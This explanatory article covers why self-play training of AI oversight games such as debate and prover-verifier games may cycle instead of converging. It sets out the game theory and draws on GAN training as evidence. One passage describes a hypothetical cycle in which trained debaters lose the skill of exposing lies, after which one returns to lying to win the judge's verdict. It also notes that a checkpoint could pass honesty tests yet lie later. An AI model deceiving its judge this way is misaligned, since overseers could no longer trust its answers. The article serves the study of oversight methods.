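# Strategy cycling and nonconvergence in the self-play training of oversight games

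## Oversight games and what it means for their training to converge

An oversight game is a training game in which AI players compete for a weaker judge's verdict, under rules that should make honesty the winning strategy. Developers usually train a language model by having a person or another model score its answers. That stops working once the scorer can't tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct. An oversight game adds a player who gains by exposing errors, in the hope that the judge can then judge correctly while knowing much less. A player is honest when it gives the answer it has best reason to think true. Its honesty rate is the share of questions on which it does so, though experiments mostly measure accuracy instead.

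Most of the theory of oversight games concerns equilibrium, the state in which neither player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Training is a long series of small updates in which each player adjusts to an opponent that is also adjusting. The players' strategies may settle, or they may cycle, with each strategy replaced by one that beats it until an old one returns. If honesty is part of the cycle, a model could become honest during training and later stop being honest, even though the rewards haven't changed.

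### Debate, proposer-critic games and prover-verifier games

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the original debate game. Two AI players see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks the winner. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them makes a statement the judge can rule on. The judge doesn't have to weigh everything about Alaska and Bali, because a single line of argument between strong opponents is evidence about how all the other lines would have gone. The rules don't require either player to lie, and both may defend the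 same answer. After training, a user needs only the opening answer.

In proposer-critic games, a prover answers the question, a critic comments on the answer, and a judge rules on that answer alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tests a version in which the prover might write a program and the critic might produce an input on which it fails. The critic may also agree with the prover, so both can win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) sets the two players fully against each other. The prover solves a competition-style mathematics problem, the critic attacks the solution, and a weaker model with frozen weights votes eight times on whether the final answer is right. If six of the eight votes favor the prover, the prover receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The critic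 is therefore rewarded for any doubt it raises in the judge, whether or not that doubt is justified.

In a prover-verifier game, the judge, or verifier, usually learns as well. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the idea with yes-or-no questions. The verifier earns reward for the correct answer, while the prover earns reward whenever the verifier answers yes, so their rewards conflict only when the correct answer is no. In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether an image contained a blue plus sign. The prover learned to send the coordinates of the plus, and the verifier learned to accept only coordinates that checked out. When an image had no plus, the prover sent the most convincing patch it could find, and the verifier rejected it.

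*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applied the prover-verifier game to language models and grade-school mathematics. The prover was told to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". It was rewarded for convincing the verifier of a correct solution in the helpful role and of a wrong one in the sneaky role. The verifier learned from known answers to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a variant in which a separate model solves the problem and the helpful and sneaky players only write up proofs.

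*Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) fits these closely related games into one framework. In this framework, debate has two provers and many rounds of messages, while the game of Anil and colleagues has one prover that sends a single message. The difference that matters most for convergence is whether the judge stays fixed or is trained along with the players.

### Equilibrium, best response and self-play

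A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. In Kenton and colleagues' setup, the players' rewards add up to one instead of zero, which doesn't change the equilibria. A best response is a strategy that earns the most against an opponent whose strategy is fixed. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other.

Some games have no equilibrium in which both players stick to one move. In rock-paper-scissors, every move loses to another, and the only equilibrium has both players choosing each move a third of the time. An equilibrium in which at least one player randomises is a mixed equilibrium. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a strategy first, knowing the other will choose a best response to it.

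In an oversight game, a strategy is the model's whole policy, which covers how it answers every question and responds to every argument. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) explicitly requires an equilibrium over policies, where neither player could raise its expected reward by switching to a different policy. A player can still lose many individual debates at such an equilibrium.

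In self-play training, a model improves by playing against copies or versions of itself. Kenton and colleagues have a single model play both prover and critic under different prompts, with roughly half of each training batch for each role.

Although debate looks like chess, where both players see everything, Irving and colleagues speak of Nash equilibria rather than optimal play. This is partly because some versions of debate have simultaneous turns, and partly because a model's limited capacity can make a game of perfect information behave like one of hidden information. An optimal player has no need to randomise in chess, but often does in games of hidden information such as poker. So it isn't safe to assume that the equilibrium of a real debate game is one fixed way of arguing.

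### An honest equilibrium, reaching it, and staying there

People discussing oversight games tend to conflate three claims: that the game has an honest equilibrium, that training reaches an equilibrium, and that the policy stays there as training continues. Irving and colleagues hoped all three were true, and based that hope on a further claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

The theory in "AI safety via debate" supports only the claim about the equilibrium. The paper proves that with optimal play, a judge limited to quick computations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes optimal play from the start, so it doesn't cover learning.

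Anil and colleagues show that a good equilibrium does not guarantee successful training. They compared eight versions of their game, which differ in who commits to a strategy first and when the players see the problem. When both players commit at the same time and see the problem afterwards, gradient descent converges on a toy problem, but this version also has useless equilibria. If the verifier ignores the prover, the prover has no reason to send anything informative, and then the verifier has no reason to start listening. In the versions where the verifier commits first and sees the problem later, every equilibrium is a reliable way of checking answers, but Anil and colleagues proved convergence only from starting points near the equilibrium. Kirchner and colleagues, whose theorem also concerns a verifier that commits first, add that with neural networks nobody can guarantee finding such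 an equilibrium efficiently.

Buhl and colleagues separate the claims most carefully, because they are sketching a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe to use. They propose that a developer argue separately that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, that the system rarely errs at any such equilibrium, and that its error rate will not drift afterwards. As evidence of convergence, they suggest showing that further training brings diminishing returns and that the outputs look roughly reasonable. They acknowledge that this supports at most a local equilibrium, which no small change of policy improves on, though a quite different policy might.

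Against drift, they propose to keep training the system on debates while it is in use. This is a sensible response to new kinds of question but a much weaker one to cycling, where the updates themselves would be moving the policy away from honesty. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, conceded in its 2025 alignment agenda that its guarantees concern equilibria, and that it still needs "some reason to believe that converged training implies game equilibria". Learning theory provides such a reason for convex problems, in which going downhill always leads to the lowest point, but training a neural network is not a convex problem.

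### Last iterate, time average and exploitability

"Training converges" can itself mean different things. Let $x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_T$ be the policies a player holds at successive steps of training. The last iterate is $x_T$, the policy at the end. The time average is the mixture of all of them, which for simple games is

$$\bar{x}_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t .$$

To play the time average of a set of neural networks, one would pick a saved network at random before each game.

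In rock-paper-scissors, a player could play only rock for a thousand games, then only paper for a thousand, then only scissors for a thousand. Its time average would be exactly the equilibrium mixture, but its last iterate, the strategy it is currently playing, would not have converged. An opponent who notices which move the player is repeating could win every game until the player switches.

Exploitability puts a number on that weakness. It is the amount an opponent trained specifically against a policy can gain beyond the game's equilibrium value. If $A$ is the table of payoffs to the first player, $x^\top A y$ is what that player earns on average when it uses mixture $x$ against mixture $y$. With $v$ as the value of the game at equilibrium, the exploitability of $x$ is

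$$v - \min_{y} x^\top A y .$$

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, $v$ is 0. Always playing rock has exploitability 1, and playing each move with equal probability has exploitability 0. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two players' exploitabilities add up to the duality gap. Other papers, including *DiffFP* (2025), measure how much each player could gain by switching to a best response. In a two-player zero-sum game, these gains also add up to the duality gap.

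The gap is zero exactly at Nash equilibria, so last-iterate convergence means that the gap of the current policies shrinks to zero. As *On the Convergence of Alternating Regret Matching Algorithms* (2026) points out, the policies may still keep moving among several equilibria without approaching any single one. That would be harmless in an oversight game whose equilibria were all honest, but not in a game like the simultaneous one of Anil and colleagues. *On Separation Between Best-Iterate, Random-Iterate, and Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games* (2025) defines a weaker notion, which requires only that some of the policies along the way come ever closer to equilibrium, even if later policies move away again.

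Most theorems that guarantee convergence concern the time average of the players' strategies. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned with the best single strategy in hindsight. If both players of a zero-sum game learn so that their regret per round shrinks to zero, their time averages approach a Nash equilibrium, a result that *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (2026) traces to Freund and Schapire in 1999. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) bounds the equilibrium gap of the averages after $T$ rounds by the players' total regret divided by $T$. The same paper notes that this implies nothing about the last iterate, and that many standard learning algorithms cycle or behave chaotically even in simple two-player games. Developers normally release a single network, so users interact with the last iterate or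 some other individual checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training).

### The cycle that Irving, Christiano and Amodei described

Irving and colleagues raised this worry in the 2018 debate paper. The success of self-play in board games gave them hope, but they knew of no theory that explained why it should converge stably to optimal play. They imagined a bad cycle in which both agents learn to be honest and, along the way, learn to point out flaws. Once both are honest, they forget how to point out flaws, or at least how to point out lies. Then one of them goes back to lying and wins for a while.

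This was a thought experiment, and the paper reports no training run in which it happened. Against an honest opponent, a player who could expose a lie gets the same reward as an equally persuasive player who couldn't, so the reward does nothing to preserve that skill. Updates made for other reasons can then erode it. Once the skill is gone, the two players are no longer at an equilibrium, because lying has become a best response. Their exploitability has risen, even though their honesty rate and win rates are unchanged.

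Forgetting may not go so far in practice. Real models make mistakes, so a player always has some flaws to practise on, and the critic in Kenton and colleagues' game gets no reward unless it keeps attacking. But honest mistakes may be easier to catch than lies designed to survive inspection, which is perhaps why Irving and colleagues added "or at least" to the second step.

Their partial remedy was to train against a pool of opponents from different steps of training, which they wrote can sometimes prevent such cycles but is not guaranteed to work and is not always necessary. They gave Go as an example. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, trained AlphaGo's policy against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself to keep it from adapting too narrowly to its current version. AlphaGo's successors did not use a pool. According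 to Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, AlphaGo Zero generated its practice games with the best player so far, which a new player replaced only after winning by a margin of 55%. AlphaZero dropped that test and always played its latest network, and it still beat a version of AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40.

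AlphaZero's results in Go are evidence that self-play can work without old opponents, but Go is a favorable case. Its rules score every game without error, which a fallible judge cannot do for a debate. AlphaZero also searches ahead before each move, so it can rediscover a refutation that its network has partly lost.

If Irving and colleagues are right about the cycle, a checkpoint's honesty depends on when the developer saved it. Stopping early in the cycle produces an honest model that can also catch lies, while stopping late produces a dishonest one. A checkpoint saved between these points would pass every test of honesty but start lying if training continued, which Buhl and colleagues recommend. The developer also could not save many checkpoints and keep the most honest. Kenton and colleagues, who saw no clear cycling in their own run, point out that developers cannot choose checkpoints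 by accuracy when nobody has the correct answers, as is the case for the tasks oversight games are meant to handle.

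## Why competing learners circle an equilibrium instead of reaching it

The cycle that Irving and colleagues imagined depends on forgetting, but learners can circle an equilibrium without forgetting anything. Two players who each control a single number are enough. One player picks $x$, the other picks $y$, and the first pays the second

$$f(x,y) = xy .$$

The only equilibrium is $x = y = 0$. Suppose both numbers start out positive, so the first player is paying the second. The first player lowers $x$ to pay less, while the second raises $y$ to earn more. Eventually $x$ turns negative, the payment reverses, and the second player begins to lower $y$. Once $y$ is also negative, the first player gains by raising $x$ again. The players circle the equilibrium because each adjusts to the other's current number while that number is also changing.

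### Gradient steps in the game xy

In simultaneous gradient training, both players take a step of size $\eta$ at the same moment, and each responds to the other's old position:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_t .$$

If we square both equations and add them, the cross terms cancel:

$$x_{t+1}^2 + y_{t+1}^2 = (1+\eta^2)\,(x_t^2 + y_t^2).$$

Every step therefore multiplies the distance from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1+\eta^2}$, which is greater than 1 for any step size. The distance grows because each step follows a tangent to a circle around the equilibrium and ends slightly outside that circle. With $\eta = 0.1$, the players complete a lap in about 63 steps. Their distance from the equilibrium is about 1.6 times its starting value after 100 steps and about 145 times after 1,000. Smaller steps slow the drift but don't stop it. With $\eta = 0.01$, the players need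 10,000 steps to make as many laps as they made in 1,000 steps with $\eta = 0.1$, and they end up about 1.65 times as far from the equilibrium as they started.

If the players take turns, the second player responds to the new $x$, so $y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta x_{t+1}$. This change stops the outward drift. The quantity $x^2 - \eta xy + y^2$ now stays constant, which for any $\eta$ below 2 keeps the players on an ellipse around the equilibrium, so they never converge to it. With $\eta = 0.1$ the ellipse is almost a circle, and the distance from the equilibrium varies by only about 5%.

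As the step size shrinks to zero, the updates become $\dot{x} = -y$ and $\dot{y} = x$, where a dot means the rate of change over time. Then $x^2 + y^2$ changes at the rate $-2xy + 2xy = 0$, so the path is a circle whose radius depends only on the starting point.

### Matching pennies and replicator dynamics

Players who choose probabilities can circle in the same way. Their situation is closer to an oversight game, where a policy gives every possible answer some probability. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a point from the second if the coins match and loses a point to the second if they don't. At the only equilibrium, each player shows heads half the time.

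Replicator dynamics is a model from evolutionary biology in which a strategy becomes more common when it does better than average. If a player uses strategy $a$ with probability $x_a$, and $v_a$ is that strategy's payoff against the opponent's current mixture, then

$$\dot{x}_a = x_a\Big(v_a - \sum_b x_b v_b\Big).$$

Reinforcement learning on language models follows a broadly similar principle, since it raises the probability of outputs that earn more than average.

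Let $p$ be the probability that the first player shows heads and $q$ the probability that the second does. In matching pennies, the formula becomes

$$\dot{p} = 2p(1-p)(2q-1), \qquad \dot{q} = -2q(1-q)(2p-1).$$

Now take the product $H = p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$. Its logarithm changes at the rate

$$\frac{1-2p}{p(1-p)}\,\dot{p} + \frac{1-2q}{q(1-q)}\,\dot{q} = -2(2p-1)(2q-1) + 2(2p-1)(2q-1) = 0 .$$

So $H$ never changes. It reaches its maximum of 1/16 at the equilibrium, and the points that share any smaller positive value form a closed loop around it, so players who start on a loop stay on it. Suppose the first player starts at 90% heads and the second at 50%. The second player shifts toward tails to avoid matching, and reaches 10% heads just as the first player, now losing, falls back through 50%. The first player continues down to 10%, the second moves back toward heads, and both later return to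 where they began.

Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System*, compare this circling to the motion of a weight on a frictionless spring. When the players of matching pennies use gradient descent in continuous time, one player's strategy behaves like the weight's position and the other's like its momentum. The distance to the equilibrium stays constant, as the spring's energy does. They prove that a broad class of learning rules in zero-sum games has a conserved energy of this kind, even when there are many players and each uses a different rule.

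### Recurrence in larger games

*Cycles in Adversarial Regularized Learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) extended the result to zero-sum games with any finite number of strategies. It covers a family of methods called "follow the regularized leader", in which each player keeps a running total of what every strategy would have earned so far. The player then chooses the mixture that maximises its expected total minus a penalty, or regulariser, which is usually smaller when probability is spread over many strategies. A penalty based on entropy gives replicator dynamics, and one based on squared probabilities gives a form of gradient learning.

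The argument needs a fully mixed equilibrium $(x_1^*, x_2^*)$, one in which both players use every strategy with positive probability. Mertikopoulos and colleagues define a quantity $G$ that measures how far the players' running totals are from those that would produce this equilibrium. For replicator dynamics,

$$G = -\sum_a x^*_{1a}\log x_{1a} - \sum_b x^*_{2b}\log x_{2b},$$

which in matching pennies is just $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log H$. Let $u$ be the first player's payoff, so that the second player's is $-u$. Then $G$ changes at the rate

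$$u(x_1,x_2^*) - u(x_1^*,x_2) .$$

Every strategy gives the opponent the same payoff against a fully mixed equilibrium strategy. Both terms therefore equal the value of the game, so their difference is zero and $G$ stays constant. The players cannot approach the equilibrium because $G$ has its minimum there.

A constant $G$ also keeps the differences between the running totals bounded. A strategy's payoff depends on what the opponent is doing and not on the player's own mixture, so a cloud of starting points in the space of these differences keeps the same volume as it moves. Henri Poincaré proved in 1890 that when a system preserves volume and its paths stay bounded, as this one does, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. Mathematicians call this Poincaré recurrence.

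The theorem doesn't limit how long a return takes. In matching pennies the path is a simple loop, but with many strategies the players might take longer than any training run to return. A training curve with no visible repeating pattern is therefore weak evidence against recurrence.

Regularisation of this kind doesn't prevent cycling, because the penalty stays the same size while the running totals can keep growing. Methods that converge usually apply a penalty to the payoff at every step.

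Training also changes the game itself, for instance when the mix of questions shifts. In *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games*, Fiez, Sim and colleagues (2021) proved that learning is still recurrent when the payoffs change in a repeating pattern and the equilibrium stays fixed. If either condition is missing, recurrence can fail.

### When the equilibrium leaves some strategies out

Many games have no fully mixed equilibrium, because some strategies are too weak to appear in any equilibrium. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move that lost to the other three, no equilibrium would use it. Mertikopoulos and colleagues show that in such games $G$ falls while the players still put weight on strategies that no equilibrium uses. As the probability of those strategies approaches zero, $G$ becomes nearly constant. In the four-move game, the players would almost stop using the fourth move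 but would keep cycling among rock, paper and scissors.

These dynamics settle on a single point only if the game has exactly one equilibrium and neither player randomises there. An oversight game would meet this condition if its only equilibrium paired one honest way of answering with one way of criticising. In other games, the dynamics would still eliminate a lie that has zero probability in every equilibrium, but a lie that has positive probability in some equilibrium could keep recurring.

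### Multiplicative weights and finite steps

The recurrence result holds in continuous time, but real training takes finite steps. The finite-step version of replicator dynamics is the multiplicative weights algorithm, which multiplies the probability of each strategy by $e^{\eta v_a}$ and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Each round therefore shifts probability toward the strategies that earn more.

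Bailey and Piliouras (2018), in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games*, showed that when a game has a fully mixed equilibrium, this algorithm moves away from it. They measured the distance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares two probability distributions and is zero only when they are identical. In one step, a player's divergence from its equilibrium strategy changes by

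$$\log \sum_a x_a e^{\eta v_a} - \eta \sum_a x^*_a v_a .$$

The first term is at least $\eta\sum_a x_a v_a$, because the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms. If we replace the first term with this lower bound, the two players' changes sum to $\eta$ times the rate of change of $G$, which is zero. The total divergence therefore never falls, and it rises whenever the strategies a player is using have unequal payoffs.

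As in the game $xy$, finite steps turn a closed loop into an outward spiral. Probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, so the players end up near the edge of the strategy space, where each plays an almost pure strategy. Bailey and Piliouras proved the same for other regularisers and for step sizes that shrink slowly. A model trained this way would almost always answer in one way, then switch to another.

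### Why the time average settles anyway

These learners still have low regret. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that, with continuous updates, a player's average regret after time $t$ is at most $\Omega/t$, whatever the opponent does. Here $\Omega$ is the difference between the largest and smallest values of the regulariser. For replicator dynamics in matching pennies, $\Omega$ is $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

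A short calculation shows why low regret brings the averages to equilibrium. Suppose the first player earned $u$ per round on average, so the second earned $-u$. Let $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ be their time-averaged strategies, $A$ the table of payoffs to the first player, and $r_1$ and $r_2$ their average regrets. The best fixed strategy in hindsight would have earned the first player $\max_x x^\top A\bar{y}$, which by the definition of regret equals $u + r_1$. In the same way, the second player could have held the first player's average down to $\min_y \bar{x}^\top A y = u - r_2$. Subtracting one from the other gives

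$$\max_x x^\top A\bar{y} - \min_y \bar{x}^\top A y = r_1 + r_2 .$$

The left side is the duality gap of the averaged strategies, so it shrinks to zero if both regrets do.

This calculation uses only averages, so it can't distinguish players who have settled from players who are still cycling. In matching pennies, a player who shows heads too often during one half of the cycle shows tails too often during the other half, so no fixed choice would have done much better over the full cycle. Yet the right opponent could exploit the player at almost any moment. Mertikopoulos and colleagues point out that convergent, recurrent and even chaotic learning can have equally low regret.

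Bailey and Piliouras (2019), in *Fast and Furious Learning in Zero-Sum Games*, proved that in zero-sum games with two strategies per player, the average regret of gradient descent with a fixed step size shrinks to zero even as the players' strategies move away from the equilibrium. Their proof depends on the geometry of that outward path.

Averaging works only if the path stays bounded. In the game $xy$, summing the updates shows that the average of $y$ over $T$ steps is $(x_0 - x_T)/(\eta T)$. With alternating steps, $x_T$ stays bounded, so this average shrinks as $1/T$. With simultaneous steps, $x_T$ eventually grows much faster than $T$. At $\eta = 0.1$, after 1,000 steps, the average position is about 1.45 times as far from the equilibrium as the starting point was, and the distance is still growing. Unlike probabilities, a neural network's parameters are not necessarily bounded.

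When a game changes during play, the players' time-averaged strategies may also fail to approach the equilibrium. This can happen in the games Fiez and colleagues study, which change in a repeating cycle, even though the equilibrium stays fixed. For two players with finitely many strategies, only the average payoffs are certain to approach their equilibrium values.

### How general the problem is

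Several results suggest that no simple learning rule can reach equilibrium in every game. In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) studied uncoupled rules, under which a player may respond to its own payoffs and to everyone's current strategies, but not to the other players' payoffs. Ordinary gradient training is uncoupled because each player's update depends only on its own reward.

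One of Hart and Mas-Colell's examples has three players in a ring. Each has two moves and earns a point for choosing differently from the next player. The only equilibrium has everyone choosing each move half the time. A small change to the third player's payoffs would shift the first player's equilibrium probability and leave the other two at one half. A rule that always finds the equilibrium must keep the first player's probability fixed at this new point. But an uncoupled rule can't use the third player's payoffs to adjust the first player's probability, so it must also keep that probability fixed at the same point in the original game. Near the original equilibrium, then, a player's own probability has no effect on how that probability changes, so a small disturbance to it doesn't correct itself. Hart and Mas-Colell show that at least one combination of disturbances must then grow.

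The theorem applies to smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time. It requires that nearby paths approach the equilibrium exponentially fast and that a single rule work for every game in a small neighborhood of the example. *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, by Hart and Mas-Colell, describes uncoupled procedures that can avoid the theorem by combining random experimentation with some memory. If a game has an equilibrium in which no player randomizes, remembering the last two rounds is enough to reach one. Hart and Mas-Colell describe these procedures as a form of search, which would be a slow way to explore the policies of a large neural network.

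Hart and Mas-Colell also exempt two-player zero-sum games. In such a game, a player who knows its own payoffs knows the opponent's too, and some uncoupled rules always converge. The exemption covers the debate game of Kenton and colleagues, where one player's gain is the other's loss. It doesn't cover the proposer-critic game of Elasky and colleagues, where both players can win, or the prover-verifier game of Anil and colleagues, whose players conflict only on some questions. Learners in these two games could still converge, but no general result guarantees it.

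Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022), in *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, proved that in some games, whatever the players know, every continuous learning process, in continuous or discrete time, fails to converge to the Nash equilibria in a strong sense. Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, describe the limits of this result. The proof uses a single game with three strategies per player. That game is degenerate, meaning that numerical coincidences leave some mixed strategy with more best responses than usual, whereas almost all games are nondegenerate. The proof also requires a measure of progress that falls at every step until the players reach an equilibrium and has the same value at all connected equilibria.

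Without those conditions, convergent rules exist. For example, the players could pick one equilibrium and move straight toward it. But computing even one step of that rule is as hard as finding the equilibrium, and computer scientists generally believe that no efficient algorithm can do that for every game. Biggar and colleagues conjecture that if a rule reached equilibrium in every game and each of its steps were easy to compute, then finding equilibria would be easy too. They also show that the usual style of proof is unlikely to settle the conjecture.

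Training can still converge in a two-player zero-sum game, whose equilibria are easy to compute when there are few strategies. The cycling in such games comes from the standard updates, and other updates, such as optimistic or regularised ones, can prevent it.

### Neural networks and the Dirac-GAN

A language model has too many possible policies to list, and its updates change billions of parameters instead of probabilities directly. The longest record of training neural networks against each other comes from generative adversarial networks, or GANs. In a GAN, a generator network produces images and a discriminator network learns to distinguish them from real ones. The generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. At equilibrium, the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator cannot tell them apart.

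In a GAN, the discriminator passes the generator a gradient that indicates how to change every pixel, whereas language models in an oversight game such as debate usually learn only from a reward. But both setups train a producer against a detector that is also improving.

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the GAN to an example with two parameters, the Dirac-GAN. All the real data sit at the point 0. The generator always outputs a single number $\theta$, and the discriminator gives any input $x$ the score $\psi x$. The generator minimises, and the discriminator maximises,

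$$L(\theta,\psi) = f(\psi\theta) + f(0),$$

where $f$ is the loss function. If $f(t) = t$, this is the game $xy$ again. The original GAN loss is $f(t) = -\log(1+e^{-t})$, which has slope $f'(0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$.

When $\theta$ is positive, the discriminator increases its slope $\psi$, which pushes the generator down toward 0. But the slope is steepest when the generator gets there, so the generator overshoots. The discriminator then reverses its slope, and the sequence repeats on the other side of 0.

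The Jacobian makes this precise. It is the matrix of how each player's direction of movement changes when either parameter changes. At the equilibrium $\theta = \psi = 0$, it is

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -f'(0) \\ f'(0) & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $\pm f'(0)\,i$. The real part of an eigenvalue determines whether a small deviation from equilibrium grows or shrinks, and the imaginary part determines how fast it rotates. Here the real parts are zero, so nothing pulls the players in. Mescheder and colleagues prove that in continuous time $\theta^2 + \psi^2$ stays constant from any starting point.

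When both players update simultaneously with step size $h$, each update multiplies small deviations from the equilibrium by $\sqrt{1 + h^2 f'(0)^2}$, so the players spiral outward at any learning rate. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) attributes this growth to the finite steps, based on a calculation in which the correction for step size gives the eigenvalues a positive real part proportional to $h$. This makes a neutral center unstable. Mescheder and colleagues found stable cycles and no sign of convergence when the players took alternating steps.

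The learners cycle largely because the discriminator has no incentive to return to its own equilibrium once the generator is perfect. When $\theta = 0$, every discriminator slope gives the same value of $L$. The cycle in the debate paper has the same problem, since a debater facing honest opponents has no incentive to stay good at exposing lies.

Real GANs can be more stable than the Dirac-GAN if the data are spread out enough for small errors by the generator to be visible in every direction. Nagarajan and Kolter proved local convergence for that case in 2017, but Mescheder and colleagues argue that natural images don't meet the condition because they occupy a thin slice of the space of all possible images. Their earlier paper, *The Numerics of GANs* (2017), attributed failures of GAN training to eigenvalues with zero real part or a large imaginary part. An eigenvalue $-a \pm bi$ with positive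 $a$ leads to convergence only if the learning rate is below $2a/(a^2+b^2)$. When rotation is much stronger than the inward pull, that limit can be impractically small.

### Gradient penalties

If the Dirac-GAN behaves like a frictionless spring, a natural remedy is to add friction. Mescheder and colleagues do this by penalising the discriminator for having a steep slope. In the Dirac-GAN the penalty is $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}\psi^2$, and the eigenvalues become

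$$-\frac{\gamma}{2} \pm \sqrt{\frac{\gamma^2}{4} - f'(0)^2} .$$

For any positive $\gamma$ the real parts are negative, and the players converge from nearby if the learning rate is small enough. With a weak penalty they spiral inward, and the rotation disappears at $\gamma = 2|f'(0)|$, which is 1 for the original loss. A much stronger penalty slows learning. With $\gamma = 4$, the slower of the two deviations shrinks about eight times more slowly than at $\gamma = 1$.

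For full-sized GANs, the $R_1$ penalty applies to the discriminator's gradient on real images and $R_2$ to its gradient on generated ones. Mescheder and colleagues prove that either penalty gives convergence near an equilibrium if the generator can match the data exactly and the discriminator can detect any deviation. They don't prove that training from a random start will get near one. In practice, $R_1$ let them train a generator on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Without it, training quickly collapsed to a narrow range of images. Two other popular fixes, the Wasserstein GAN and its gradient-penalty variant, don't generally converge even on the Dirac-GAN if the discriminator takes a fixed number of steps per generator step.

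### Attractors with no equilibrium inside

Local results are also of little use far from an equilibrium, where a neural network's loss can have almost any shape. Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Piliouras (2019), in *Poincaré Recurrence, Cycles and Spurious Equilibria in Gradient-Descent-Ascent*, modeled this with a simple zero-sum game in which each player adjusts parameters that a smooth function turns into a strategy, much as a network's weights determine its outputs. Depending on the game, gradient training could cycle or keep returning close to its starting point forever. It could also settle at a point that isn't a solution of the game, and it did so from a whole region of starting points.

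Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020), in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms*, constructed two-dimensional games, almost identical to $xy$, with attractors that contain no stationary point, meaning no point where both players' gradients vanish. A broad class of training algorithms, including the most advanced at the time, can end up in such an attractor with probability arbitrarily close to 1. These attractors are harder to escape than the circles in $xy$. The size of a circle depends on where the players start, and a little friction is enough to shrink it, but an attractor pulls in players from all around it, so a small disturbance won't free them.

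These constructed examples don't show how often large networks end up at spurious equilibria. But Buhl and colleagues propose using diminishing returns from further training as evidence in a safety case, and the examples weaken that evidence, because players stuck at a spurious equilibrium would also stop improving.

### What recent GANs show about the cure

Gradient penalties became standard in GAN training. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, tested them on a dataset of stacked handwritten digits with 1,000 equally common combinations. With $R_1$ alone, training diverged early under both losses they tried, and varying the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100 didn't help. With $R_1$ and $R_2$ together, training was stable, but the classic loss still produced only 693 of the 1,000 combinations, while a loss that compares each generated image with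 a real one produced all of them.

Huang and colleagues prove local convergence with either penalty, so in theory $R_1$ alone should have been enough. They attribute its failure to the start of training, when the networks are far from equilibrium and a powerful discriminator penalized only on real images can become extremely steep on generated ones. The theorem doesn't cover this stage because it guarantees convergence only near equilibrium.

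*Scalable GANs with Transformers* (Hyun, Lee and Heo, 2025) used approximate versions of both penalties, but simply making the networks bigger still often caused divergence. At the same learning rate, a wider network's outputs change more in a single step, so Hyun and colleagues reduced the learning rate in proportion to the width. When they gave their second-smallest model the learning rate of the smallest, it diverged. With the adjustment, all four sizes trained reliably, and the largest set a record among one-step image generators on ImageNet. This fits the analysis of the Dirac-GAN, where convergence with a penalty still requires a small enough learning rate, though Hyun and colleagues didn't test whether the divergence involved rotation.

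The most recent case is *ROAD*, in which Li, You and Huang (2026) did long training runs on a one-step generator based on SDXL, a text-to-image model that normally needs many steps to produce an image. They measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better. Even with an $R_1$ penalty, quality improved quickly at first, then oscillated and slowly got worse. Standard remedies for a discriminator that has memorised its training data made almost no difference.

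Li and colleagues trace the decline to a random transformation applied to every image the discriminator receives, normally drawn once and kept for the whole run. When they swapped in a new transformation without retraining, the discriminator's average margin between real and generated images fell from about 5 to about 0. The discriminator had learned to tell the images apart only under the original transformation, and the generator had learned to produce images that scored well under it. Drawing a new transformation every 5,000 steps made training much steadier and improved the best FID from 14.54 to 12.08. A stronger gradient penalty brought it down to 11.03. Li and colleagues write that the new draws improve the balance between the two networks but do "not settle" it.

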